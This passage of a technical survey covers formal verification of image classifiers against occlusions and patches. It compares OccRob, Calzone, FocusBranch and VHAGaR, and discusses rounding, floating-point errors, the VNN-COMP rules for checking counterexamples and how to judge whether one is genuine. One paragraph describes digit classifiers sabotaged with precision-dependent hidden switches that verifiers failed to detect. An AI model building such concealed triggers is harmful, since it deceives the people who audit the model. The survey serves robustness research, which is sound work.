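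The allowed changes are also much smaller than those a sticker can make. With ε = 0.1, four pixels can each change by only 0.05 if all four change equally, whereas turning four white pixels black requires ε = 2. A 2 × 2 window has 729 whole-pixel positions on a 28 × 28 image, and the fixed grid's groups cover only 196 of them. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the grid may not fit physical patches well.

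They also turn the solver's pixel values into pictures. One shows a 7 altered towards a 0. The method had proved that no allowed change turns this 7 into a 0, so the picture can't be a successful attack. Another seems to draw a 0 over a 2 that the method could not verify. It might fool the network, but the paper doesn't report running the network on it. To get a usable candidate, one could keep the change in the most altered group, undo the rest and test the result.

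The paper's claim that its method is the first formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks is true only in a narrow sense. OccRob had already searched for both the position and the pixel values of a local change in 2023 and returned confirmed counterexamples. VHAGaR listed patches among its supported changes in 2024. The new contribution is the group-based formulation and its relaxation, which can prove robustness but can't by itself produce a counterexample.

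### Verifiers for scattered pixels

Few-pixel verifiers allow any t pixels in the image to take any value. On a 28 × 28 image there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels, so a verifier can't check every choice separately.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, avoids most of this work by checking larger sets of pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a network keeps its label however 50 particular pixels change, it also keeps its label when only five of them change. One proof for the large set therefore applies to every subset of it. The verifier must choose the large sets so that every possible group of t pixels lies within at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection of sets a covering design.

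With seven pixels and t = 2, there are 21 pairs to check. The seven triples 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367 contain all of them. If the verifier can prove each triple safe, it needs seven queries instead of 21.

A failed query on a large set doesn't prove that an allowed counterexample exists. Calzone's fast verifier, GPUPoly, relies on a relaxation, so the failure may be spurious, and even a real failure might need more than t pixels to change. Calzone therefore covers the failed set with smaller sets and tries again. When a failed set has exactly t pixels, Calzone calls an exact mixed-integer verifier. If that verifier finds a misclassified image, the image is an allowed counterexample and Calzone reports that the network isn't robust.

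Larger first sets mean fewer queries but more failures, so Calzone samples 400 sets of each size up to 99 pixels to estimate how often GPUPoly succeeds and how long it takes. It then chooses the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected time. Shapira and colleagues improved the coverings in a successor, CoVerD, which verified robust images 2.8 times faster on average for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five.

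Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, divide the problem more flexibly. Each subproblem in their tool, FocusBranch, consists of a set of pixels and a minimum number of changes that must fall inside it. With a budget of five changes, one subproblem might require at least two to lie in a set of 40 pixels and let the others lie anywhere. To bound the margin, FocusBranch uses a linear relaxation, works out how much each pixel could lower the margin, and adds up the largest effects the subproblem allows. If the bound is too weak, the tool either shrinks the set or fixes one more changed pixel. It calls an exact solver only after fixing all five, and only this step can return a misclassified image.

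With five pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved robustness in 641 of 740 cases. An improved version of CoVerD proved it in 375, and the original CoVerD in 100. Deng and colleagues had first removed the images on which an attack found a failure within the budget, so these figures measure how often the tools prove robustness and are little evidence of how well they find counterexamples.

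A proof that a network is robust to a few changed pixels also covers small patches. For example, robustness to any four changed pixels implies robustness to every 2 × 2 patch. A 5 × 5 patch would need a proof for 25 pixels, and the experiments with these tools stop at six. Few-pixel counterexamples are rarely occlusions, because the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image. Of the roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four pixels on a 28 × 28 image, only 729 form a 2 × 2 square.

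Calzone's principle may be more useful for occlusion than the tools themselves. An 8 × 8 window contains 16 positions of a 5 × 5 window, and 36 such windows can contain all 576. If a verifier could prove the network robust to patches in each of them, 36 queries would replace 576. The verifier could divide any window that fails into four 6 × 6 windows, and any of those that fail into four 5 × 5 windows. Each 8 × 8 window has 64 free pixels, which is within Calzone's range of set sizes, although 64 adjacent pixels may be harder to verify than 64 scattered ones. A misclassified image from a failed 8 × 8 query would count as a counterexample only if all its changes fitted inside one 5 × 5 window.

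The table compares the methods on the assumption that they have unlimited time and that the solvers make no rounding errors.

| Method | Allowed occlusions | Complete? | Result when robustness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccRob | Uniform with a fixed colour, or multiform; the window can move | Yes at whole-pixel positions | Position and pixel values |
| Branch and bound, one query per position | Uniform, multiform or patch at whole-pixel positions | Yes | Pixel values at a known position |
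| VeRAPAk, one query per position | Multiform or patch at whole-pixel positions | Not guaranteed; some regions may stay undecided | Many sets of pixel values at a known position |
| Exact mixed-integer program with position variables | Uniform, multiform or patch, in any window on a finite list | Yes | Position and pixel values |
| Group-lasso relaxation | Limited changes to k groups on a fixed grid | No | No proof, and at most an unconfirmed candidate |
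| Calzone and FocusBranch | Any values for up to t pixels anywhere | Yes | Pixel locations and values, seldom inside one window |

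## When a counterexample is genuine

A counterexample shows a real fault only if it passes three tests:

1. The occlusion is allowed. It changes pixels inside one window only and gives them valid values.
2. The network as people actually run it, on an image that a computer can store, gives a different label.
3. The new label is wrong for the occluded image.

A computer can run the first two tests, though rounding makes them harder than they look. The third depends on what the picture still shows, which a person has to judge.

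An occlusion can break the rules obviously, as with the brightness of −1.5 in Goyal and Dutta's example, or very slightly. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so they treat a condition as met when the error is below a small tolerance. Suppose a 5 × 5 window covers part of a 28 × 28 image, and each of the 759 uncovered pixels can drift by a tolerance of 0.0001. If every pixel drifts by that much and each drift lowers the margin by 0.0001, the margin falls by 0.076 from drift alone. Rebuilding the image from the original and the occlusion removes this drift.

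### Rounding to 256 levels

Verifiers usually let a pixel take any real value from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file stores only multiples of 1/255. Saving a counterexample therefore changes it slightly, and if it lies near the boundary between two labels, the saved image can fail to be a counterexample.

Suppose a window covers two pixels, both with brightness 102/255, or 0.4, and a multiform occlusion may change each by up to ε = 0.05. Label A's score is the sum of the two pixels, and label B's score is always 0.703. The original image is labeled A, with a score of 0.8. The verifier lowers both pixels to 0.35, which reduces A's score to 0.70, so the label changes to B.

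The value 0.35 corresponds to level 89.25, and the nearest whole level is 89. But 89/255 is about 0.349, which is more than 0.05 below the original, so the rounded occlusion isn't allowed. Level 90 is allowed, but A scores 0.706 there and keeps the label. Since 90 is the darkest allowed level, no image that fits in the file format is a counterexample, even though the network fails on continuous pixel values.

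The problem is partly the choice of ε, because 0.05 is 12.75 pixel levels, which is not a whole number. With ε = 12/255 the verifier would have proved robustness, and with ε = 13/255 it would have found a counterexample that remains one after the image is saved.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presents a well-known attack, describes the damage from rounding pixel values to whole levels as slight, and suggests repairing it by trying neighbouring levels, one pixel at a time. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found that the damage could be severe. They ran 20 attack and verification tools, mostly with default settings. For 14 of them, some of the resulting images no longer fooled the network after rounding. The success rate of the 2016 attack fell from 100% to 10%.

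Verifiers were also affected, with Planet falling from 100% to 46%. MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, found counterexamples for 42% of 100 digits, but none survived conversion, probably because it looks for the smallest disturbance that changes the label, which lies right at the decision boundary. DLV and SafeCV, which search only values that survive conversion, lost no counterexamples. For one simple attack, changing ε from 0.3 (76.5 levels) to 76/255 removed a small loss.

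None of these tools confined its pixel changes to a window. Rounding should affect occlusions less, because it changes only the covered pixels, each by at most 1/510. A black square at a whole-pixel position needs no rounding, but a window positioned between pixels does, because its edges produce intermediate greys.

A proof of robustness for all continuous pixel values also covers the images that a computer can store, because they are a subset. To find a counterexample that remains valid when stored as an image, one can have the verifier search for a larger failure, in which the new label's score exceeds the original label's by at least τ instead of only equalling it. If this search finds nothing, the network may still fail by less than τ, so proving robustness requires the original query.

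### The network in actual use

Verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but the network in use computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Its result can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

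The same paper uses sums like this as hidden switches inside a digit classifier. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another depended on the order of addition, and its accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. None of the ten verifier configurations in the experiment reliably detected the precision-based switch.

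These networks were sabotaged, whereas in an ordinary classifier such differences are usually tiny and matter only when two labels have almost the same score. Because they can still matter, the final check of a counterexample should use the deployed program, with its usual hardware, precision and batch size. This check is far easier than extending a proof to the deployed program, which would require bounds for every order of addition that might occur.

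Ties need the same check. OccRob's query is satisfied if another label scores at least as high as the original, so its solver may return an exact tie. Many programs break ties by choosing the first tied label in the list, which may be the original.

A verifier's answer of "unsafe" is weak evidence until somebody has run the counterexample. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network programs with known answers. The verifiers were wrong 213 times. This is 3% of all runs, but most runs were inconclusive, and 22% of the conclusive ones were wrong. In 203 of the 213 errors, the verifier reported a safe program as unsafe.

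### How the verification contest checks counterexamples

At VNN-COMP, the annual contest for network verifiers, the organisers have to settle disputes in which one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample. The tool that reports the counterexample must supply the input. The organisers ignore the output scores that the tool reports and run the network on that input themselves.

Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the task's conditions. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because a network can be robust on the original set of inputs and fail on a slightly larger one. One tool could then prove robustness while another found a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules.

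The 2025 scores seem to contain an example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 tasks taken from SoundnessBench. In the main scoring, α,β-CROWN got full points for counterexamples on all 50, while NeuralSAT got full points for proving 12 of the same tasks and CORA for proving 18. When the organisers also scored the contest with a small tolerance, all 30 proofs counted as errors, and NeuralSAT's total on these tasks fell from 420 points to −1,500.

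The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet the original conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and there are three possible results:

- If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any proof of the same task.
- If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that reported a proof.
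- Otherwise the answer is incorrect and costs 150 points, compared with 10 points for a correct one.

Some 2026 entries did badly under these rules. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and it had no accepted counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't settle every case. The reference run is itself a floating-point computation, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might get a different verdict on another machine. It therefore makes sense to report an occlusion's margin along with the new label, since a verdict with a margin of −2 will be the same on another machine but one with a margin of −0.00001 may not.

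### Planted counterexamples

The contest can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench doesn't need a tool to find one, because Zhou and colleagues planted its counterexamples and know where they are.

To plant a counterexample, researchers choose an altered input near the edge of the allowed set and assign it a wrong label. Training stops pushing the network towards that label once the label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find. Elsewhere in the allowed set, fixing one weakness tends to reopen another, so training reuses attacks from the last 300 rounds. Half the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every task is a failure.

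α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou produced false proofs repeatedly. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN declared all nine inputs robust in one configuration and six in another, while NeuralSAT declared nine and three robust. The library these two tools share mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its mean. It treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on 19 of 20 planted inputs on two vision transformers, a more elaborate type of network.

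The 2026 contest included a newer version of the benchmark, with 60 tasks. SuperSimple, the entry that relies on an ordinary attack, found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 that the organisers accepted, and Vibecheck, the runner-up, found 39. The verifiers found far fewer in the original tests, although those used different networks. The 2026 results are the clearest evidence that a verifier can find failures that an attack can't.

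These failures would probably disappear in real images, though, because pixel values there are rounded to 256 levels. On the two networks with measurements, the average distance from a planted point to the boundary was less than 0.001 per input number, and rounding can move a pixel by twice that. The benchmark can still catch errors in verifiers, since its synthetic inputs aren't rounded this way.

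### When the new label is also right

The contest and SoundnessBench don't examine whether the new label is a mistake, but *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does. It gives each image a set of acceptable labels, because a badly written digit may reasonably pass for a 4 or a 9. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's new label is in the altered image's set.

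The experiments used α,β-CROWN on three networks for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 1,000 images per network. The changes were faint noise over the whole image, with ε of 0.03 or 0.05, rather than occlusions. Since nobody could inspect thousands of counterexamples, other classifiers replaced the expert, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. A label was acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, assigned it.

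The paper gives false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each rate matches only one network at one noise level. Across all networks, the published counts total 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%).

Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples from one network of each kind by eye:

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
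|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, false positives by eye as well | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the classifiers missed | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives by eye | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts give 11.4%, which agrees with the 88.63% it reports for genuine counterexamples. The classifiers were a poor substitute for a person. They missed more than half of the false positives among the digits and more than three quarters among the photographs, and they dismissed 17 genuine counterexamples. The human judgments are also hard to assess because the paper doesn't report how many people judged the images or whether they agreed.

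The final experiment changed the query to rule out any label that the group of classifiers had given the unaltered image. If they had labelled it 4 and 9, for example, some other label had to score higher than both for the verifier to report a counterexample. On the MNIST network, only 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%) now looked like false positives on visual inspection.

False positives fell by 57, but the verifier proved only 13 more images robust. For most of the remaining images, it evidently found a different counterexample with a label that was clearly wrong. So rejecting a counterexample as a false positive doesn't show that the image is robust, because there may well be a worse one.

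### When the occlusion hides the evidence

Noise of 0.03 per pixel is barely visible, so the false positives in that experiment came mostly from digits that were already ambiguous. An occlusion, however, can make a clear image ambiguous.

If a black square covers the lower-left curve of a clear 8, the remaining shape looks like a 9. A verifier reports a counterexample if the network classifies the image as a 9, but a person who had never seen the original might do the same. A white square can make a 9 look like an 8 by closing its open side, in which case the occlusion adds evidence as well as hiding some.

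The query that worked for noise doesn't help with this, because it takes the acceptable labels from the unaltered image. That is reasonable when the altered image looks nearly the same. Here, all nine classifiers would probably label the complete 8 as an 8, so the only acceptable label would be 8, and the verifier would still report the 9 as a counterexample.

If a square covers the first digit of a "30" speed sign, only the red circle and the zero remain visible. The sign could then be 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 or 80, and nothing in the picture favours 30. A network that still outputs 30 passes the robustness check, but it may only be defaulting to the most common sign or using some accidental feature of the photograph. If it outputs 80, it fails the check, even though 80 is consistent with everything visible.

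How likely a counterexample is to be genuine depends on the type of occlusion. A multiform occlusion with ε = 0.05 leaves the strokes visible, so a label change is nearly always the network's mistake. The risk of a false positive grows with ε and the size of the window, and is greatest for uniform squares and patches, which can cover a stroke completely. OccRob's counterexample on the 70 sign came from limited changes to 25 pixels, and it is genuine if a person can still read the 7.

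Some counterexamples can be recognised as genuine without an expert. If the window covers only background, the whole object is still visible and the new label is wrong. With uniform occlusions, another check is to keep the window in place and change its colour. The uncovered pixels stay the same, so if the network answers correctly with a grey square and incorrectly with a black one, missing evidence can't explain the difference. This check is unreliable when the square's colour makes it look like part of a digit, as with the white square on the 9.

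### What to require instead

Local robustness requires the network to keep its label. There are at least two alternative requirements. One allows the network to give any label that a competent person would accept for the occluded image. Another allows it to abstain by answering "unsure" when the evidence is too weak, but never to switch to another label. The table shows how the three requirements treat the same answers.

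| Occluded image | Network's answer | Keep the label | Acceptable label | Keep the label or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with its lower-left curve covered | 9 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 8 with its lower-left curve covered | 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 30 sign with the 3 covered | 80 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 30 sign with the 3 covered | Unsure | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 30 sign with some background covered | Unsure | Fail | Fail | Pass |

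Accepting any plausible label works for the digits but works badly for the sign, because a car that reads a covered 30 as 80 has made a defensible but dangerous guess. Abstaining is better there, but if abstention were always accepted, a network that always abstains would pass every check, including the one in the last row, where abstaining is unjustified. A sensible rule requires the network to keep its label while the object is still recognisable and allows it to abstain once the object isn't.

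Verifiers can handle all of this with ordinary conditions on the scores. If the network abstains unless its highest score leads the next by at least τ, a counterexample is an occluded image on which a wrong label leads every other label by at least τ. If τ = 1 and the occluded 8 gets 2.6 for "9" and 2.1 for "8", the lead is 0.5 and the network abstains.

The acceptable labels for an occluded image depend on the position of the occluding window. A verifier that queries each position separately can use a different set of labels for each, so this poses little technical difficulty. Choosing the sets by hand is a bigger problem because a single digit has 576 positions, although most windows that miss the digit can keep the original label automatically.

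Afzal and colleagues mention another option, affinity robustness, which Leino and Fredrikson proposed in 2021. An expert lists groups of labels that are easy to confuse, and for some number k, the network's k highest-scoring labels must stay the same and fall within one group. If 8 and 9 form a group, the two may swap ranks. Using the same groups for every image saves work, but it allows this swap for a complete 8 as well as a covered one.

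Verification against occlusion already depends on opinion, because somebody labelled the original image, chose the size of the window and decided which colours to allow. All of these alternatives add an expert's opinion about which labels are acceptable, and the objection to this is partly justified, since people turn to verification to replace opinion with proof. But it matters more when the expert decides. If people fix the label sets before the verifier runs, the sets become part of the property, and the proof is as exact as any other. If they judge each counterexample afterwards, knowing the original label and hoping that the network passes, they can explain away almost any failure. For the same reason, the judges should see the occluded image without having seen the original.

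The objection is strongest against using other classifiers as the expert. They may share the fault under investigation, especially if they were also trained only on complete images, and their labels would then include the mistake the verifier found. Doubtful labels should stay out of the set of accepted labels, because a set that is too wide hides real failures, whereas people can inspect and reject the extra counterexamples produced by a set that is too narrow.

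## What counterexamples reveal about why a network fails

A genuine counterexample proves that a network fails on one image under at least one allowed occlusion. On its own, it is poor evidence of how common such failures are, what causes them, or whether the occlusion pattern the solver found is typical of them.

Suppose a 5 × 5 patch changes the label only when each of its 25 pixels lies in one particular half of its range. A solver may well find a filling that changes the label, although only about one in 34 million (2²⁵) random fillings would do so. The solver's output would look much the same if half of all fillings changed the label.

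The pattern may also contain much irrelevant detail, because the solver stops at the first values that meet its conditions. For a multiform occlusion or a patch, one can remove this detail by restoring the covered pixels to their original values one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. The pixels still covered at the end are all needed for this failure, though restoring pixels in a different order might leave a different set.

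Even a simplified pattern shows only which changes matter. If a network classifies a 70 sign as 30 when a window covers part of the 7, the training data may have contained too few 70 signs, or the network may rely on a single edge of the digit. The counterexample could look the same in both cases. Distinguishing between these causes requires results from many window positions, window sizes and images.

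### A map of positions

OccRob splits the possible occlusion positions into cells and stops at the first counterexample. Running every cell's queries to the end instead would produce a map of the cells. A cell is safe if the verifier rules out every wrong label there, failing if it finds a counterexample for any of them, and undecided otherwise.

A map should take about as long as a proof of robustness, because both need every query to finish. In OccRob's multiform experiments, proving robustness took on average more than twice as long as finding a single counterexample.

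In a small example, a 4 × 4 picture of a 7 has white pixels (1) along the top row and right-hand column, and black pixels (0) everywhere else. The first three pixels of the top row are p, q and r, and the bottom-left pixel is d. A toy network scores label 7 as p + q + r, label 1 as a constant 1.5, and label 2 as 3.5d. For this picture, label 7 scores 3, label 1 scores 1.5 and label 2 scores 0, so the network labels it 7.

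A 2 × 2 patch fits in nine positions:

| Position of the patch | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Fails, label 1 | Fails, label 1 | Undecided |
| Middle | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Bottom | Fails, label 2 | Safe | Safe |

At the top left and top middle, the patch can blacken two of the three pixels that count towards 7. That leaves 7 with a score of 1, so label 1 wins. At the top right it covers only r, so 7 keeps a score of at least 2 and the position is safe. But suppose the verifier runs out of time before proving this, as it might on a real network. At the bottom left, the patch can turn d white, which gives label 2 a score of 3.5.

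These failures have different causes. The patches at the top hide part of the bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, so the new label may be a false positive. The patch at the bottom left leaves the whole 7 visible, which means the network gives far too much weight to one corner pixel. OccRob would probably miss the corner fault, because it would start with label 1, the runner-up on the original picture, and stop after finding a failure at the top.

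A table of confused labels takes more work, since the verifier has to check every wrong label even in cells that have already failed. Here label 1 is reachable at two positions and label 2 at one. Over many images, such a table shows which confusions recur and which may come from one odd photograph.

### How much of a failing cell fails

The map marks a cell as failing whether half of the possible fillings change the label or only one in a billion does. In the toy network, the bottom-left patch fails when d is above 6/7, which happens for one in seven random fillings. The two top patches fail when the values of the covered pixels that count towards 7 add up to less than 0.5, which happens for one in eight.

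*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a program that estimates this share for real networks. It builds up a region of fillings that provably leave the label unchanged, and estimates the region's size by random sampling. On traffic signs, with patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, the target was a region covering 90% of all harmless fillings. PREMAP2 reached this target within ten minutes in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one.

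When Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 patch over a speed-limit sign, only one position, near the digit 5, stood out slightly. Most random fillings don't change the label, so a counterexample can be genuine but very unusual among the allowed patterns.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. If one filling in a million changes the label, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. A solid black square, which is what a piece of tape looks like, almost never appears when each pixel gets its own random value. The share of fillings that change the label therefore depends heavily on which fillings one considers likely. PREMAP2 lets the user assign weights to the fillings, and in one experiment on a dark photograph the weights favoured patches no brighter than the rest of the picture.

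Undecided cells may also hint at why a network fails. PREMAP2 had difficulty at several positions around the 5, including some where hardly any sampled fillings changed the label. Björklund and colleagues attribute this to the network being highly non-linear there, since other speed-limit signs differ only in the first digit.

They tested the idea on pictures that each combined a traffic sign with three unrelated images. Ranking positions by the share of harmful fillings always pointed to the sign, but for about a fifth of the pictures no sampled patch changed the label. Adding running time as a second criterion brought the ranking close to the best of three standard methods for explaining a network's output. So a cluster of undecided cells may well mark a part of the picture that matters to the network, though it doesn't show that the network fails there.

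### The smallest failing occlusion

Verification queries can also be used to find the weakest occlusion that changes the label. For multiform occlusions, bisection works because every change allowed at one ε is also allowed at any larger ε. A failure at 0.1 therefore implies a failure at 0.2, and a proof of robustness at 0.2 also covers 0.1. If ε is a whole number of pixel levels from 1/255 to 255/255, eight checks are enough to find the smallest value that fails. If a check times out, the search can continue on either side of that value and return a range.

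Bisection also works for the window size, because a multiform occlusion includes every smaller one inside its window. A uniform occlusion doesn't include the smaller ones, so bisection can give the wrong answer. Suppose a network fails for a 3 × 3 black square but not for any other size up to 5 × 5. Bisection starting at 5 × 5 would find no failure and wrongly label all the smaller squares safe.

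OccRob's published counts for multiform occlusions show what the smallest ε can reveal. Guo and colleagues checked the same images at five values of ε, and since failures carry over to larger values, subtracting neighbouring counts gives the level at which each image first failed. For a 5 × 5 window:

| Smallest tested ε that changes the label | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 9 |
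| 0.10 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 1 |
| No failure found | 8 | 2 |

Nine of the 21 signs fail at ε = 0.05, where the window hides nothing. Missing evidence can't explain those errors, so the network must be oversensitive to faint local changes. More than half of the digits that fail do so only at 0.30 or 0.40, where the changes may begin to affect how the strokes look. Some digits may have failed at a smaller ε than the table shows. Up to 7% of digit queries timed out at the larger values of ε, and a time-out can hide a failure.

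The smallest occlusion that makes the network fail is also a more useful example than the first one the solver finds. But the occluded image lies close to the boundary between two labels, so rounding its pixel values may remove the error.

### Occlusion sensitivity maps

Position maps resemble the heat maps that Zeiler and Fergus made by sliding a grey square across an image, a much older method that takes less computation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they used the square to test whether a network was recognising the object itself or just using its surroundings.

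*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes two ways to draw the result, colouring each position either by the correct label's score or by the network's most likely label. The maps looked sensible for a photograph of a Pomeranian, but the network confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly, which the paper treats as a reason to investigate further.

The size of the occluding square affects the resulting map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chooses 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those regions contained evidence for another label.

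On the toy 7, a 2 × 2 grey square (0.5) lowers the score for 7 by 1 at the top left and top middle, by 0.5 at the top right, and not at all elsewhere. The label stays 7 at all nine positions. The map of these drops correctly shows that the bar matters, but it doesn't show the fault in the corner. A white square at the bottom left changes the label to 2. It changes only the score for 2, so the fault would appear in a map of the margin but not in a map of the score for 7.

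A sensitivity map needs only one run of the network per position, so it is a sensible first step. It can show which regions the network depends on, but it can't rule out failures with other colours.

### Verified explanations

A verified explanation is a set of pixels whose original values are enough to guarantee that the label stays the same, even if any of the other pixels change by up to ε.

An early method, VeriX, finds such a set by taking the pixels one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the network stays robust when this pixel can change along with all the pixels already freed. If it does, the pixel stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX fixes the pixel at its original value and adds it to the explanation. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free groups of pixels together and halves a group when the proof fails.

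With ε = 1, the method frees the 12 pixels that the toy network ignores. It can also free p, because label 7 still scores at least 2 without it. It has to fix q and r, because blackening either one along with p makes label 1 win. It also fixes d, so the explanation is q, r and d, which includes the corner pixel that the grey square missed. If the method had reached r before p and q, it would have freed r and fixed p, q and d.

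Because all the free pixels can change at once, a verified explanation also proves that any window containing only free pixels is safe from multiform occlusions with the same ε. In the toy example, this gives all five safe cells on the map. The reverse doesn't hold, since the top-right window is safe even though it contains r.

Time limits are a problem on larger networks. Under the standard definition, a pixel goes into the explanation if its query times out, just as if the verifier had found a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network for digits. The explanations took about four hours each and averaged 452 of the 784 pixels, all of them included because their queries timed out.

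Their program, FaVeX, can instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and leave them free in later queries. This gives the search for counterexamples more room. FaVeX also starts with large groups of pixels and switches to single ones when the groups stop helping, and it can reuse the case splits from the previous query. Before starting a full search, it takes the closest miss from the last attack and varies only the newly freed pixel. The average times for MNIST digits were:

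| Network | ReLUs | Images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 100 | 21 seconds |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 100 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, three layers | about 25,000 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, seven layers | about 230,000 | 3 | 74 minutes |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the fully connected networks used the standard definition and a smaller ε, while the convolutional ones used the new grouping with ε = 0.25. On the smallest network, VeriX's one-by-one method took 183 seconds and the halving method took 65. On the largest, FaVeX found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

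De Palma and colleagues call these 207 pixels "counterfactual". In one of their pictures, such pixels form a recognisable change to the digit, which is much easier to interpret than an explanation that covers half the image.

However, a counterfactual pixel isn't enough to cause the error by itself. The image that changes the label may also alter any of the pixels freed earlier, of which there are often several hundred. The label change only becomes possible when the counterfactual pixel is freed too. The altered pixels can be anywhere in the image, so these images are generally not occlusions. The grouping also depends on the order in which the program visits the pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs on the seven-layer network, four orders produced between 467 and 729 counterfactual pixels on average.

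### From one image to the whole classifier

The methods discussed so far start from a particular image. VHAGaR, the mixed-integer tool from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, searches for a confidence level above which a given occlusion can never change the label, whatever the image. Confidence here is the margin on the original image.

The toy network has such a level for a black 2 × 2 square at the top right. The square can lower the score for 7 only by darkening r, which takes away at most 1, and it can't raise any other label's score. So if the network labels an image 7 with a margin above 1, the square can't change the label. The picture of the 7 has a margin of 1.5, so it is safe. The level can't be lower than 1, because an image with p = q = 0.75, r = 1 and d = 0 has a margin of exactly 1, and the square reduces that margin to a tie.

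VHAGaR computes a lower and an upper bound on the level. Each counterexample it finds shows that the level is at least as high as the confidence of the original image, and each proof lowers the upper bound. When the two bounds meet, VHAGaR has found the exact level.

In the experiment that turned a 2 into a 3 with a black 3 × 3 square, VHAGaR's upper and lower limits met within three hours. The limits were still 10.1 apart for the same mixed-integer program without VHAGaR's shortcuts, and 86.6 apart for Marabou. The paper doesn't give the units. For confidences inside such a gap, it is unknown whether the occlusion can succeed.

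Repeating the calculation for every pair of labels gives a confusion table for the classifier itself. With a 5 × 5 black square near the centre, the level was 13 for turning a 5 into a 0 and only 2 for turning a 5 into a 4. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen conclude that the second change is much harder to cause, because it works only on images that the network barely classified as a 5 before the square was added.

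For images labelled 0, they also divided the image into 4 × 4 squares and calculated the level for a patch in each square. The network was most vulnerable at the centre, where the digit is. When any wrong label counted, patches in the background could also change the answer. They suggest that designers use such maps to choose a defence.

The main objection to these results is that the images behind them may be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say that excluding such images would require a formal description of meaningful ones, which generally doesn't exist.

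Their own figures suggest that this matters a great deal. As a comparison, they placed the same black squares on the images of a 70,000-image dataset and recorded the most confident one whose label changed. The table gives averages over pairs of labels for one MNIST network, as percentages of the highest confidence that any image can reach:

| Black square | Level found by VHAGaR | Most confident dataset image that changed label |
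|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, top-left corner | 9% | 0% |
| 3 × 3, near the centre | 9% | 1% |
| 5 × 5, near the centre | 20% | 4% |
| 9 × 9, near the centre | 36% | 9% |

The first row is the clearest case. The corners of MNIST digits are normally black, so a black square there usually changes nothing. VHAGaR's counterexamples must therefore have bright pixels in the corner, which are rare in handwritten digits. For the central squares too, the counterexamples reach confidences several times higher than any dataset image that failed.

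The proofs don't have this problem, because a statement about all images includes the realistic ones. Any digit with a confidence above the level for its label is safe from that square, whether or not it was in the dataset. But the guarantee may apply to very few digits. The most confident images in the dataset reach about 30% on average, so some of them exceed the 20% level for the 5 × 5 square, but typically none reach the 36% level for the 9 × 9 square. Testing a black square on real digits is a better way to find out which of them it affects.

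## Using counterexamples to repair a network

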